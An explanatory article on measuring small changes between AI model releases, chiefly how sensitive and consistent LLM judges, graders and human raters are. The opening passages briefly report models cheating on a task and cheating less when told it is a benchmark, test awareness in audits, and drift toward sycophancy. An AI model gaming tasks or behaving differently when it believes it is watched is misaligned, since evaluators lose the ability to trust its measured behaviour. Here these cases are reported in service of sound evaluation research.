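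*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reports a small experiment with a task that tempts models to cheat. Adding a line that said the task was part of a benchmark cut Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%, but Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%. Fable 5.2 therefore cheated less than Fable 5.1 by 23 percentage points without the line and by 46 points with it. The results come from a single task, and peralice calls them very tentative.

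Making tests more realistic can itself distort comparisons between model versions. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added a filter for implausible auditor behaviour and rewrote the seeds, which together cut signs of test awareness in Claude models by a median of 47%. Several models also scored lower for taking drastic action without being asked. The researchers read the transcripts and found that the temptations had become less obvious and that some models had missed them. Anyone who compared an old version's score on the original test with a new version's score on the revised one could have mistaken the lower score for better behaviour.

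### How system cards report small changes

Developers usually publish these comparisons in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. The cards' summaries often describe small differences in words rather than numbers. In July 2026, Anthropic called Claude Opus 5 its most aligned model to date on the automated behavioural audit. By September, it was describing Mythos 5.1 as "a slight regression" on overall misaligned behaviour. The Opus 5.5 card describes the model's election integrity results as slightly lower than Opus 5's "but within the margin of error".

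A margin of error usually leaves out bias from the judge or the auditor. A difference within that margin also isn't evidence that nothing changed. With 1,800 scenarios, a real increase in the rate of a behaviour from 3.1% to 3.3% would fail to reach statistical significance about 94% of the time.

This matters more when models come out every few weeks. Anthropic's argument that Mythos 5.2 is safe enough to release mostly describes changes from earlier assessments. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz likes the format but worries that Anthropic will dismiss each small change, much as comparisons between successive GPT-4o updates could have missed a gradual rise in sycophancy.

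Suppose a behaviour starts at 3.1% and rises by 0.2 percentage points with every release. A test of 1,800 scenarios would miss nearly every individual increase. After ten releases the rate would be 5.1%, and the same test would have about an 86% chance of detecting the difference between the first version and the last. To make that comparison, a developer would have to keep the old version and run it again with the current scenarios, auditor and judge.

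## Experiments with small changes of known direction

Researchers who compare releases don't know the true size of a change, so they also test graders on small changes they make themselves, such as bugs they insert into code. They take a text, alter one thing whose effect on quality they know, and check whether the grader responds. They can also alter something that shouldn't matter, or nothing at all, and check that the verdict stays the same.

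### Invariance and sensitivity as two numbers

Chen and colleagues, who insist on testing graders both ways, describe an LLM judge with two numbers. Write J(x) for the judge's verdict on a text x, and J(Tx) for its verdict on the same text after an edit T:

S = probability that J(Tx) = J(x), for edits that leave the construct unchanged

R = probability that J(Tx) ≠ J(x), for edits that change the construct

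S measures invariance and R measures sensitivity, and a perfect judge would score 1 on both. Whether an edit should change the verdict depends on the criterion. Making a sentence more formal should affect a verdict on its tone but not one on its accuracy. The size of an edit is a poor guide to whether it should matter, since changing "some" to "all" can make a claim false, while a rewritten paragraph may still make the same claims.

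S and R do not limit each other. A judge that always gives the same verdict has an S of 1 and an R of 0, while one that changes its verdict after every edit has an S of 0 and an R of 1. Judges that react at random can have any combination in between. Years of work on making judges ignore length or answer order can therefore raise S without providing any information about R.

Averaging S and R hides which kind of error a judge makes. Both of these useless judges average 0.5. A judge with an S of 0.95 and an R of 0.31 misses most real changes, while a judge with 0.63 for both reacts to more than a third of harmless ones, yet both average 0.63.

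S and R also depend on the cut-off that turns a judge's grades into verdicts. If few edits can cross the cut-off, S is high and R is low. Chen and colleagues therefore asked every judge for a numerical grade and chose a cut-off for each that kept S at 0.90 or above. Otherwise one judge could have looked more sensitive than another just because its cut-off was easier to cross.

### One sentence, edited three ways

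The construct in this experiment was whether a scientific claim goes beyond its evidence. A claim can do this by covering more cases than anyone studied (scope) or by sounding more certain than the results justify (strength). The table shows an edit of each kind, and a harmless edit, to a sentence from the paper's introduction.

| Edit | Sentence | Should the verdict change? |
|---|---|---|
| None | The method may improve performance in this basin. | |
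| Wider scope | The method may improve performance in all basins. | Yes |
| Stronger commitment | The method improves performance in this basin. | Yes |
| Format only | **The method may improve performance in this basin.** | No |

Suppose the evidence is one small trial with mixed results. The second sentence extends the claim to places nobody tested. The third is about the same place as the original but presents a tentative result as settled. Because the third sentence differs from the original only by a missing word, a reader looking for added content could easily miss the change.

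One language model wrote the edits. A second, from a different model family, checked that the facts were the same and that only the intended feature had changed. Three people judged whether an edited claim went further than the evidence supported, because leaving that to either model would only have tested one model against another. They saw both versions in random order, along with the evidence, and didn't know which one had been edited.

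The annotators labelled 478 pairs, made up of 144 scope edits, 144 strength edits and 190 edits meant to be harmless. On average, two annotators agreed on 85% of pairs and on about 90% of the scope and strength edits. Only two pairs received three different answers.

A majority of annotators agreed that the edited version claimed too much for 246 of the 288 scope and strength edits, and only those went into the test. Many of the other 42 restated a single observation as a general fact, and the annotators mostly agreed that this hadn't changed the claim. Without the human check, those faulty edits would have counted against the judges.

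The harmless edits caused more trouble. Some were supposed to lengthen a sentence without changing its meaning, but the model padded the sentence with phrases such as "as is well known", which add a claim. A filter removed most of these phrases. One annotator still thought that describing something more precisely changes what a sentence claims, and the other two rarely agreed. Chen and colleagues dropped both kinds of lengthening edit. The final S covers formatting, formality and word order, so it doesn't show whether the judges ignore length.

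### What people saw and the judges missed

On average, the seven judges kept their verdict after nearly all the harmless edits (S = 0.945), but changed it after only about a third of the edits that people had recognised as overclaiming (R = 0.319).

| Judge | S | R | R, scope edits | R, strength edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.917 | 0.561 | 0.629 | 0.500 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | 0.906 | 0.447 | 0.474 | 0.423 |
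| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.968 | 0.408 | 0.474 | 0.349 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 0.958 | 0.309 | 0.405 | 0.223 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 0.906 | 0.245 | 0.362 | 0.140 |
| GLM-4.7 Flash | 0.979 | 0.168 | 0.239 | 0.107 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.979 | 0.093 | 0.095 | 0.092 |

Claude Haiku 4.5 was the most sensitive judge but also erratic. When it regraded an item, it gave the same grade only 41% of the time. If random variation explained its high R, its verdict would have changed about as often after harmless edits, but it changed after only 8% of them. R is therefore hard to interpret without S.

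The next table shows how often the judges changed their verdict after each kind of edit.

| Edit | Kind | Verdict changed |
|---|---|---|
| Extending the claim to another field | Scope | 44.5% |
| Strengthening a quantifier, such as "some" to "all" | Scope | 44.5% |
| Removing the conditions of the study | Strength | 37.9% |
| Restating one observation as a general fact | Scope | 35.8% |
| Widening the population | Scope | 29.9% |
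| Adding a word such as "substantially" | Strength | 23.5% |
| Removing a hedge such as "may" | Strength | 21.0% |
| Reordering clauses | Harmless | 8.4% |
| Making the sentence more formal | Harmless | 5.3% |
| Changing the format | Harmless | 2.9% |

Chen and colleagues conclude that judges notice a wider claim more readily than a more confident one. The gap in R averaged 0.121 (95% interval 0.052 to 0.189) and had the same sign for all seven judges, though it was almost zero for Llama. The two kinds of edit don't separate completely, because the judges noticed missing conditions more often than two of the four scope edits. Chen and colleagues also state in the abstract that pressure to be accurate affects scope and strength in opposite ways, but they say in the body that nobody has run that experiment yet.

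The comparison with people isn't quite fair, because the annotators saw the two versions together while the judges graded each sentence separately, which is harder. But the model that had checked the edits was given both versions, and it reported a broader claim in only 24% of 957 scope edits and 9% of 794 strength edits. People hadn't examined all of those edits, but about 85% of the ones they did examine had worked as intended, so faulty edits can't explain most of the misses.

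All seven judges are small or inexpensive models, and the strongest current models may do much better. Still, the result undermines the common assumption that a grader consistent enough to detect differences too small for people to see will also detect the ones people do see.

### Labels that surface features can predict

Developers can validate a judge without finding out how much it misses, and Chen and colleagues blame the public datasets that researchers use for validation. Most of these datasets contain pairs of answers with the better one labelled, and a judge scores well if its choices match the labels.

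Chen and colleagues trained simple programs to predict the labels from surface form alone. One counted words, another counted things like punctuation and digits, and the third looked at short sequences of characters. None saw any evidence about which answer was right. Guessing would succeed 50% of the time, but the best program matched 67.4% of the human votes in MT-Bench, 62.4% of the labels in both RewardBench and RewardBench 2, and 54.7% in RM-Bench. (The paper gives a range of 55% to 67% for five datasets, but the fifth, HelpSteer2, contains single ratings and has no comparable figure.)

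RewardBench was designed to keep judges from scoring well by preferring long answers, but it overcorrected. A judge that always chose the shorter answer would be right 59.7% of the time. RM-Bench avoids most of this problem by presenting each answer in three different styles.

These results make agreement with human votes weaker evidence that a judge understands what it grades. A judge that matches 70% of MT-Bench votes is well above chance but barely beats a program that uses only surface features. Chen and colleagues propose measuring the gap between the best such program's score and the rate at which people agree with the labels, since a judge can demonstrate understanding only within that gap. If people agreed 80% of the time, the gap would be about 13 points on MT-Bench and 25 on RM-Bench.

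This doesn't prove that judges rely on surface features. The programs learned from each dataset's own labels, and they did much worse in the two cases where Chen and colleagues could try one on a different dataset. The labels also aren't necessarily wrong, since people may prefer longer answers because they contain more useful information. But a judge that mostly responds to the length of answers can get a validation score similar to that of a judge that understands them.

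### Showing a judge the same answer twice

Usami, Hara and colleagues (2026) tested the simplest case, a change of zero. In *LLM Judges Have Dark Current*, they gave judges two identical answers and counted how often the judges chose a winner instead of calling a tie. The title refers to the small current that light sensors produce even in the dark.

In the main study, two Qwen models each judged 102 questions from RewardBench 2. For each question, they compared a good answer with itself and then with a worse answer of similar length. They did this under neutral instructions and under strict ones that told them to choose a winner only if it had a material advantage. Neither model ever preferred one of two identical answers. With no such errors in 102 trials, the one-sided 95% upper bound on the true error rate is 2.9%.

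A judge that passed that test could still fail to pick the better answer. Qwen2.5-32B chose the better answer 82% of the time under the neutral instructions but only 59% under the strict ones, because the number of comparisons it called a tie rose from one to 67 out of 204. Conversely, in a later run with neutral instructions, gpt-oss-120b stated a preference between identical answers in 2 of 102 trials but chose the better answer 89% of the time.

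In a larger test with 485 new questions, another Qwen model invented no preferences and did well overall. But on questions about following precise instructions, it chose the better answer in just 38% of comparisons under the strict instructions. If an update mainly changed how well a model followed precise instructions, this judge could miss the change or get its direction wrong.

The first version of the paper reported that Llama-3.1-8B chose a winner between identical inputs 67% of the time. In the revision, Usami and colleagues found that all those failures involved empty or blank answers. With ordinary text, the model called a tie in all 40 trials.

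Llama also compared 60 pairs of answers that met the same requirements in different words. It chose a winner every time, and in 58 of the pairs it chose the same position before and after the researchers swapped the answers. This test is closer to a real comparison than one with identical texts, because two versions of a model rarely give identical answers. However, somebody has to establish that the differently worded answers are equally good.

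Usami and colleagues wrote 96 pairs of programs that looked different but gave the same output for every permitted input, which they checked exhaustively. Three newer judges called every pair a tie, whichever program came first. They were also good at telling correct programs from faulty ones. Qwen3.8 did so about 95% of the time and gpt-oss-120b every time. The programs came from only eight simple templates, so the judges might do worse on longer programs.

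A test like this has to allow ties. *BayesJudge* (2026) shows that forced choices can't separate real preferences from guesses. If a judge without a tie option picks version B's answer 60% of the time, B may be better in 60% of cases and worse in 40%. But B may also be better in only 20%, with the judge guessing at random in the other 80%. Showing each pair in both orders separates a preference for an answer's content from a preference for the first position, because only the content preference follows the answer when the order changes. *Judging the Judges* (2026) measures the positional preference directly by using pairs of identical answers.

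Researchers can also vary the judge's instructions instead of the answers. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) introduces typos, line breaks and synonyms into the prompt, on the principle that trivial edits shouldn't change the scores much.

### The smallest change that people and models can see

With images, researchers can make a change gradually larger until somebody notices it. Chen, Tian and colleagues (2025) used this method in *Just Noticeable Difference for Large Multimodal Models* to compare 12 people with 20 models that accept images. They distorted each picture in up to 100 steps and asked the model at each step whether it saw a difference from the original. To avoid counting lucky guesses, they required the model to keep noticing the difference at the next steps. The table gives the average first step at which each noticed a difference,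 so lower numbers mean finer perception.

| Distortion | People | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blur | 1.24 | 1.25 | 1.27 |
| Camera angle | 1.13 | 1.50 | 1.33 |
| Noise | 2.24 | 7.76 | 8.69 |
| Contrast | 3.42 | 14.96 | 15.57 |
| Brightness | 8.91 | 20.26 | 19.66 |
| Faint text overlay | 1.73 | 25.15 | 20.37 |
| JPEG compression | 52.68 | 41.28 | 44.38 |

For most distortions, people detected smaller changes than even the two models that did best overall, often by a wide margin. The exception was JPEG compression, which GPT-4o detected at a quality setting of about 60 out of 100, while people detected it only at about 48.

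The people looked for flicker as one image replaced the other, which makes small changes easier to spot than comparing two still pictures. The models' thresholds depend partly on any bias towards answering yes. In a pilot test on contrast, a small Qwen model reported a difference in 75% of comparisons in the weakest range, where people could see none. That could reflect fine perception or a bias towards yes, and only a test with identical images could distinguish the two. Such a bias is unlikely to explain the JPEG result, because GPT-4o had typically answered no at about 40 weaker steps.

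These models are old, but newer ones have similarly uneven perception. In *OddGridBench* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy on colour differences rose from 59% for the smallest to 95% for the largest, while its accuracy on size differences rose only from 2.5% to 18%. In *VDiff-Bench*, Wan, Zheng and Chang (2026) tested 11 recent models, including Grok 4.3 and Kimi K3, and found persistent failures on noise and texture. *VLM-SubtleBench* (2026) reports a remaining gap between models and people in comparing similar images.

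Models can also react to differences that people overlook. *Evaluating Stochastic Collapse and Implicit Bias in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) describes a picture of four roses, identical except for a 1% blur on one, which people don't notice without a deliberate comparison. Asked to choose a rose at random, Claude 4.6 picked the blurred one in 44 of 50 trials in English and all 50 in Chinese. Random choice would give about 12 in each language. However, the blurred rose was third in the row, and two other models favoured the second, which was unaltered. A preference for the third position could produce the same result, and ruling that out would require testing the blurred rose in other positions.

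Detection thresholds for images are as uneven as the sensitivity of the translation metrics. GPT-4o could detect smaller changes in compression than people could, but text overlays had to change more than ten times as much for GPT-4o to notice as for people. The text judges were also uneven, noticing "all" twice as often as a missing "may". However, the image thresholds can't tell us how small a change in empathy or accuracy a text grader can detect.

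### Raters who disagree but find the same effect

Human ratings can be more sensitive than the agreement between raters suggests. Singh, Eyasir and colleagues (2026), in *The Effects of Incremental Instruction Delivery on Language-Model Creative Writing*, had six small models write stories from 160 briefs. Each model wrote two stories per brief, one with the full brief given at once and one with the same requirements given one at a time over five to nine messages, for a total of 960 pairs. LLM judges, mainly Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra, scored all the stories from 1 to 5 on five qualities.

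Three volunteers rated 50 of the pairs without knowing which story was which. Their agreement was poor, with Krippendorff's alpha ranging from 0.04 for originality to 0.23 for craft. But when Singh and colleagues averaged the ratings and compared the stories within each pair, the volunteers clearly preferred the stories written from a full brief. They rated those stories higher for structure in 35 of the 50 pairs, lower in 10 and equal in 5.

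Averaging works because much of the disagreement is unrelated to which story is better. A rater's strictness cancels within each pair, and differences in taste partly cancel over 50 pairs. For structure, the average differences within pairs had a standard deviation of about 0.77 (calculated from the published interval), so the standard error was 0.77/√50, or about 0.11. The effect of 0.53 was nearly five times the standard error.

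With 50 pairs, the panel had an 80% chance of detecting an effect of about 0.3 points. To have the same chance of detecting an effect of 0.1 points, it would have needed about 465 pairs, or nearly 2,800 ratings on each quality. Low agreement alone is therefore no reason to dismiss a panel that finds nothing. The smallest effect the panel could have detected is more useful for judging such a result.

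The next table compares the human effects with those from the LLM judges. A positive number means the stories from full briefs scored higher.

| Quality | Human effect (95% interval) | Automated effect | Correlation between human and automated scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structure | +0.53 (0.31 to 0.74) | +0.48 | 0.63 |
| Craft | +0.46 (0.24 to 0.67) | +0.25 | 0.62 |
| Genre | +0.35 (0.08 to 0.61) | +0.23 | 0.50 |
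| Characterisation | +0.19 (−0.01 to 0.40) | +0.05 | 0.51 |
| Originality | +0.19 (−0.01 to 0.38) | −0.08 | 0.44 |

The judges found nearly the whole human effect for structure but only about half of it for craft, although the two have almost the same correlation. Developers who looked only at the correlation column would trust the judges equally on both. For originality, the scores correlate positively even though the human and judge effects point in opposite directions.

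Comparing effects is a better test than correlation because it checks the average difference directly. Correlation has the same weakness here as with Bloom's varied transcripts. Some of these models write much better than others, so a judge can achieve a high correlation by detecting those differences, even if it measures the effect of the instructions incorrectly.

The table is an imperfect example because the automated effects come from all 960 pairs and the human effects from 50. A different mix of stories could explain the gap for craft. The gap for originality is 0.27 points, about 2.6 times its standard error, so it is less likely to be chance. Singh and colleagues don't treat either the volunteers or the judges as correct. The volunteers may have given a well-structured story higher marks for everything, including originality, or the judges may have mistaken odd plot turns for original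 ones.

A person and an LLM judge can also agree about averages but disagree about individual stories. In a separate test, one person and an LLM judge directly compared the two stories in each of 30 pairs. They reached the same verdict on overall quality, counting ties, in only 40% of pairs. A developer could reasonably use such a judge to estimate an average difference, but not to choose the better of two stories.

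This kind of check can show whether a grader tends to overestimate or underestimate effects, but it can't directly confirm an effect that people can't perceive. If a grader's scores showed about the same effect as human ratings across many changes of different sizes, and no effect where human ratings and other evidence showed none, a smaller effect in its scores would be more believable.

### From edited sentences to whole models

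Each planted edit changed one feature of a single sentence, while a model update can change length, tone, formatting and accuracy at once, across answers of several paragraphs. A judge that detects a missing hedge in one sentence may miss it in a long answer, much as HealthBench's rubrics often missed a planted clinical error.

The effect of a change on the score also depends on how often it occurs. Suppose a new version drops a needed hedge in 20% of its answers and reformats all of them. At the rates Chen and colleagues measured, the dropped hedges change the judge's verdict in 4.2% of answers (0.20 × 21.0%) and the reformatting changes it in 2.9%. If the formatting changes all push the score the same way, the artefact is more than two-thirds as large as the real effect, even though the judge's invariance to formatting is 97%.

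A low R harms a version comparison less than it might seem to, because small responses add up over thousands of answers, including shifts in the raw grades that never cross a cut-off. The larger risk is that verdicts change in the wrong direction, since R, as Chen and colleagues define it, counts any change of verdict. If the verdict changed after 32% of edits, but only 60% of those changes were in the right direction, the net movement would be only 6.4 percentage points.

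Developers could make the edits more like a real release by basing them on the differences between the old and new versions. If the new version writes longer answers with fewer hedges, they can lengthen one set of the old version's answers, remove hedges from another, and measure how much each edit changes the grader's scores. The two effects won't add up exactly to the effect of the release, because changes can interact, but they would indicate whether length alone could produce the reported difference.

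None of these experiments tests a grader on differences that people can't see. Chen and colleagues deliberately excluded such differences by keeping only the edits that a majority of annotators had recognised. Researchers could build an imperceptible difference out of visible ones by removing the hedge from 5% of 10,000 answers. They would know the direction and size of the change, and the grader would score all 500 altered answers, while a panel rating a random 200 of the 10,000 would see about ten of them.

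## Score changes caused by the grader or by formatting

When two releases of a model get different scores, researchers have to infer the cause, and their first explanation is sometimes wrong.

### GPT-4's reported decline in 2023

In the summer of 2023, many users suspected that GPT-4 was getting worse. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the model's March and June versions and seemed to confirm it. Business Insider reported that GPT-4's accuracy at identifying prime numbers had fallen from 97.6% to 2.4%. The share of its programs that would run exactly as written had fallen from 52% to 10%.

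*Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, a critique from AI as Normal Technology, found a fault in each test. In the maths test, all 500 numbers were prime, so a model that always answered "yes" would have got full marks. The critics tried 500 composite numbers and found that the March version nearly always guessed "prime" and the June version nearly always guessed "composite". They concluded that both versions were equally bad at the task and that only the default guess had changed.

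In the coding test, the June version had started putting three quotation marks before and after its programs. Chat windows use these marks to display text as code, but the testing software treated them as part of the program, so the program failed.

Chen, Zaharia and Zou revised the paper, adding 500 composite numbers to the maths test and rerunning the programs without the extra text.

| GPT-4 test | March | June |
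|---|---|---|
| Prime numbers only | 97.6% | 2.4% |
| Prime and composite numbers | 84.0% | 51.1% |
| Programs as written | 52% | 10% |
| Programs without the extra text | 52% | 70% |

Coding performance rose by 18 points rather than collapsing as it had appeared to, but the test had only 50 problems, so the gain could be luck. The maths figures imply that the March version was right about roughly 70% of the composite numbers and the June version about nearly all of them, so a test made only of composites would have shown a large improvement.

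The critics went too far in calling the two versions equally bad. They tested only composites with no factor below 30, which are the hardest kind. More than half of all composites in that range are even, and the March version could often handle the easier ones by reasoning step by step. The June version did not follow the instruction to reason, and its replies averaged four characters, compared with 638 for the March version. Asking for reasoning raised the March version's accuracy from 59.6% to 84.0%, but the June version's only from 51.0% to 51.1%. In another test, which asked for a count rather than a yes or no, accuracy fell from 83.6% in March to 35.2% in June.

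So GPT-4's responses to that prompt did change, although, as the critics argued, a different prompt might still have brought out the June version's reasoning. The quotation marks are an artefact if the test is meant to measure whether GPT-4 can write a correct program, but not if it is meant to measure whether GPT-4 follows instructions, because the prompt had asked for code only. They would also have broken any software that ran its code directly.

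Formatting can also exaggerate an improvement. When GPT-4 answered questions through a program that searched Wikipedia, its share of exactly correct answers rose from 1.2% to 37.8%. In Chen, Zaharia and Zou's example, the earlier March version had found the right answer but written it in a format the program couldn't read.

### When reporting an error counts as making one

An LLM judge can make a similar mistake. *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (Rodrigues, 2026) studied teams of three AI agents planning a trip. Rodrigues gave the booking agent a wrong destination, then compared teams whose agents saw all of one another's messages with teams whose agents saw none. A judge checked whether each output contradicted any of six facts about the trip. It flagged 28.9% of the facts as contradicted when agents worked separately and 55.4% when they shared messages.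 Rodrigues first took this as evidence that the wrong destination was spreading through the team.

The other agents were mostly pointing out the error. For example, a planner might write that the booking record lists Lisbon but the task says Barcelona. The judge would flag that output for mentioning Lisbon, even though the planner had caught the mistake.

Rodrigues had three LLM judges from different companies relabel the saved outputs, this time separating wrong facts that an agent asserted from wrong facts it only attributed to someone else. The table gives the average share of facts in each category for agents running on Claude Haiku 4.5.

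| Label | Agents separate | Messages shared | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asserted a wrong fact | 12.5% | 10.4% | −2.1 |
| Attributed a wrong fact to another source | 14.8% | 36.9% | +22.0 |
| Either | 27.3% | 47.3% | +20.0 |

The original judge had effectively measured the last row. An agent can dispute a teammate's claim only after seeing it, so sharing messages increased the judge's error along with the score. The error would have cancelled out if attributed facts had made up 14.8% of the total in both kinds of team.

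Running more trials would average out random mistakes by the judge but not this error, because each extra trial with shared messages would add more disputed claims for the judge to flag. The measured effect would stay near +20 points, even though the change in asserted errors was about −2.

A more capable judge wouldn't necessarily help either. The three new judges agreed well with one another, but they reproduced most of the false effect when Rodrigues counted every mention of a wrong fact. The original judge had followed its instructions, which were to count any incompatible statement.

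The corrected result is still uncertain, because nobody has checked the new labels against human ones and only ten trials had shared messages. Rodrigues later ran 40 new trials of each kind with two Claude models as judges. Sharing messages lowered asserted errors by 5.1 points if both judges had to agree that an error was asserted, but raised them by 1.6 points if one judge was enough. The direction of the effect is therefore unclear, but even the increase is far smaller than the 26.5 points first reported.

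In a smaller test with Claude Opus 5.5 agents, sharing messages cut asserted errors from 15.6% to 1.8%, while all mentions of wrong facts rose from 34.5% to 57.3%. These figures are based on Opus's own labels, and Fable 5.1's labels showed the same pattern. A judge that flags every mention would have rated the teams that shared messages much worse, even though they asserted far fewer errors. The same could happen to a new model version that quotes and corrects users' mistakes more often than the old one.

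### Changing the judge while the answers stay the same

Rodrigues's original judge made the same mistake throughout the experiment. Replacing a judge can also change scores, as Sunkavalli found with student essays. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* tested this on four sets of existing answers with human labels. It upgraded the judge through four sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3, from 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, and, separately, through four releases of MiniMax's M2. Two models from other families, GLM-5.1 and mimo-v2-pro, served as references.

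The table shows how often the judges matched the human labels.

| Dataset | Material | Items | Smallest Qwen3 | Largest Qwen3 | Best judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLMBar | Pairs of answers designed to mislead judges | 419 | 46.3% | 67.8% | GLM-5.1, 90.0% |
| PandaLM | Pairs of answers on varied topics | 894 | 77.9% | 76.9% | MiniMax-M2.7, 85.7% |
| Chatbot Arena | Pairs of answers that users had voted on | 1,997 | 62.5% | 68.8% | mimo-v2-pro, 74.2% |
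| Judge's Verdict | Single technical answers, graded on three levels | 200 | 59.5% | 53.0% | GLM-5.1, 68.0% |

A judge nearly 20 times as large was clearly better on the misleading pairs but no better on PandaLM. Only two of 18 comparisons between neighbouring judges showed a significant gain after correction for multiple tests, both for the step from 1.7 to 4 billion parameters, on LLMBar and Chatbot Arena. Consecutive MiniMax releases differed by at most 2.2 points.

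Replacing a judge with an equally accurate one can still change the scores. If each judges 80% of pairs correctly but they err on different pairs, they disagree on 40% of pairs. Their biases can differ too. Harmless padding swayed the smallest Qwen3 model in 54.7% of tests and the MiniMax models in about 13%. If a developer switched from that Qwen3 judge to a MiniMax judge just as a new version started writing longer answers, the new version would lose most of the undeserved credit that the Qwen3 judge would have given it.

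The software that reads a judge's verdicts can also change the result. The same study had pairs of judges debate their verdicts, which raised measured accuracy by up to 31.7 points. But the software counted any unreadable first verdict as a vote for answer A and did not record how often this happened. Some of the gain may therefore come from replies that became readable in later rounds.

Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, measured the shift in scores directly. They had old and new versions of several judges score the same proposals for machine-learning research, and found that newer judges weren't consistently stricter:

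- Qwen 3.6 was more lenient than Qwen 3.5 by a third of a standard deviation.
- GPT-5.5 was stricter than GPT-5.4 by 0.73 standard deviations.
- Gemma 4 was stricter than Gemma 3 on weak proposals by 0.80 standard deviations but more lenient on strong ones by 0.43, so its average moved by only 0.11.
- Mistral Small 3.2 gave 93% of the proposals the same score, although its written comments were still specific to each proposal.

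A uniform shift cancels out if one judge scores both versions of a model. But with Gemma's kind of shift, the new judge would report a larger gain than the old one whenever an update turned weak answers into strong ones. The new Mistral judge would miss most improvements. Zhang and Yang suggest testing a new judge on a fixed set of examples, which takes about 200 calls. Developers could then correct a uniform shift, rescore the old material if the order has changed, and reject a judge that gives nearly everything the same score.

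### Adjusting for length and style

Researchers can try to estimate how much of a score comes from length or formatting and subtract it. The best-known case is AlpacaEval, in which an LLM judge compares a model's answers to 805 instructions with a baseline model's answers. The original version strongly favoured long answers. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) reports that GPT-4 Turbo won 22.9% of comparisons with its own ordinary answers when told to be concise, and 64.3% when asked for as much detail as possible.

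Their adjustment fits a logistic regression to the judge's verdicts:

log-odds of winning = model effect + c × scaled length difference + instruction effect

The instruction effect accounts for differences in how hard the instructions are for the baseline. The scaling divides the length difference by its standard deviation and compresses extreme values, so a difference of one standard deviation becomes 0.76.

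Suppose a new model has a model effect of 0.10 and a length coefficient c of 0.8, and its answers are typically one standard deviation longer than the baseline's. Ignoring the instruction effect, the log-odds are 0.10 + 0.8 × 0.76 = 0.71, which is a win rate of 67%. To estimate the win rate for answers of equal length, the researchers set the length difference to zero. This leaves log-odds of 0.10, or a win rate of 52.5%, so most of the apparent lead came from length.

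With this adjustment, GPT-4 Turbo's win rate ranged only from 41.9% for concise answers to 51.6% for detailed ones. AlpacaEval's ranking of models also moved closer to Chatbot Arena's, with the rank correlation rising from 0.94 to 0.98.

The length coefficient is the weak point. The regression estimates it from whether the model wins more often when its answer is unusually long. But a model may write more on subjects it knows well and win because those answers are better. The regression then attributes some of that quality to length and removes it from the score.

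Adjusting for length could have removed much of the real decline in GPT-4's maths scores. The March version's replies were about 160 times as long as the June version's because they contained the reasoning that made them more accurate.

The adjustment can also reward bad answers. Dubois and colleagues cut most of a GPT-4 model's answers to a few characters, leaving intact only those that were much better than the baseline's and about as long. The raw win rate was 3.7%, but the adjusted rate was 25.9% because the regression attributed the losses to the answers' short length. Limiting the size of the length coefficient reduced the adjusted rate to 12.2%.

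Some sensitivity to length remains after adjustment. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) reports that a Llama model's adjusted win rate ranged from 23% to 29% depending on the answer length requested. This variation could be leftover bias, or some lengths might have suited the questions better.

Human votes also need to be adjusted for style. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) applied a similar regression to votes in Chatbot Arena, controlling for length, headings, bold text and lists. Length had by far the largest effect, with a coefficient of 0.249. The next largest was 0.031, for lists. After the adjustment, GPT-4o mini fell from 6th to 11th and Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* later added controls for emoji and emotional tone.

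LMSYS acknowledged that longer answers may also be better, for instance when they include their reasoning, and planned randomised trials to separate the effects of length and quality. Until someone runs such a trial on the material in question, it makes sense to report both scores.

### Reliable scores from a judge that makes mistakes

Developers sometimes cite reliability statistics as evidence that a judge works. In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, Zhu (2026) tested this with short science answers built from known sentences, so the correct marks were certain. Claude Haiku 4.5 marked each answer against a checklist of ten facts.

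One of the statistics was KR-20, which measures how consistently the items on a checklist rank the answers:

KR-20 = K/(K − 1) × (1 − Σp(1 − p) / variance of the total scores)

K is the number of items, and p is the share of answers that get the mark for an item. In the correct marks, each fact was present in about 55% of answers, so Σp(1 − p) was about 2.47. The variance of the totals was about 4.67. KR-20 was therefore 10/9 × (1 − 2.47/4.67), or 0.52.

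Haiku's marks gave a KR-20 of 0.522, almost the same as the 0.523 for the correct marks, even though Haiku credited 10.4% of the missing facts and rejected only 0.1% of those present. KR-20 couldn't reveal this leniency because its formula doesn't compare the marks with the right answers.

The two values matched partly by coincidence. Random errors at Haiku's rates would have lowered KR-20 to about 0.47. But Haiku's errors were concentrated in certain questions and answers, and when a judge is wrongly generous to the same answers on several items, KR-20 rises just as it would if those answers were really better. The spread of quality in the test material affects KR-20 even more. In Zhu's simulations, changing that spread moved KR-20 from 0.01 to 0.68 while the judge's error rate stayed at 4.72%.

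Running a judge twice has a similar limitation. One answer about refrigerators never mentioned the expansion valve, but Haiku gave it the mark for the valve. If Haiku makes that mistake every time, its scores will look stable, and a new version that does explain the valve will get no extra credit.

Zhu recommends reporting the false acceptance and false rejection rates for each line of the checklist, which requires some correct marks to compare with the grader's. Developers can also use these rates to see what to fix. Five of the 130 lines accounted for 25 of Haiku's 85 errors.

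### Tracing a change to its cause

A judge with downloadable weights is easier to keep fixed for the whole comparison, because companies withdraw old versions of the models they host. According to AI as Normal Technology, in 2023 OpenAI kept its snapshots for only a few months.

If developers have to change the judge, they can have the old and new judges score saved answers from both model versions. Suppose the old judge gives version A 70 and version B 73, while the new judge gives them 66 and 69. Both judges' scores rise by three points from A to B. Comparing the old judge's 70 for version A with the new judge's 69 for version B would show a loss of one point. This method only works if the answers were saved. Rodrigues had to withdraw an earlier version of the claim about spreading errors without re-scoring it, because those runs had saved only the judge's summaries.

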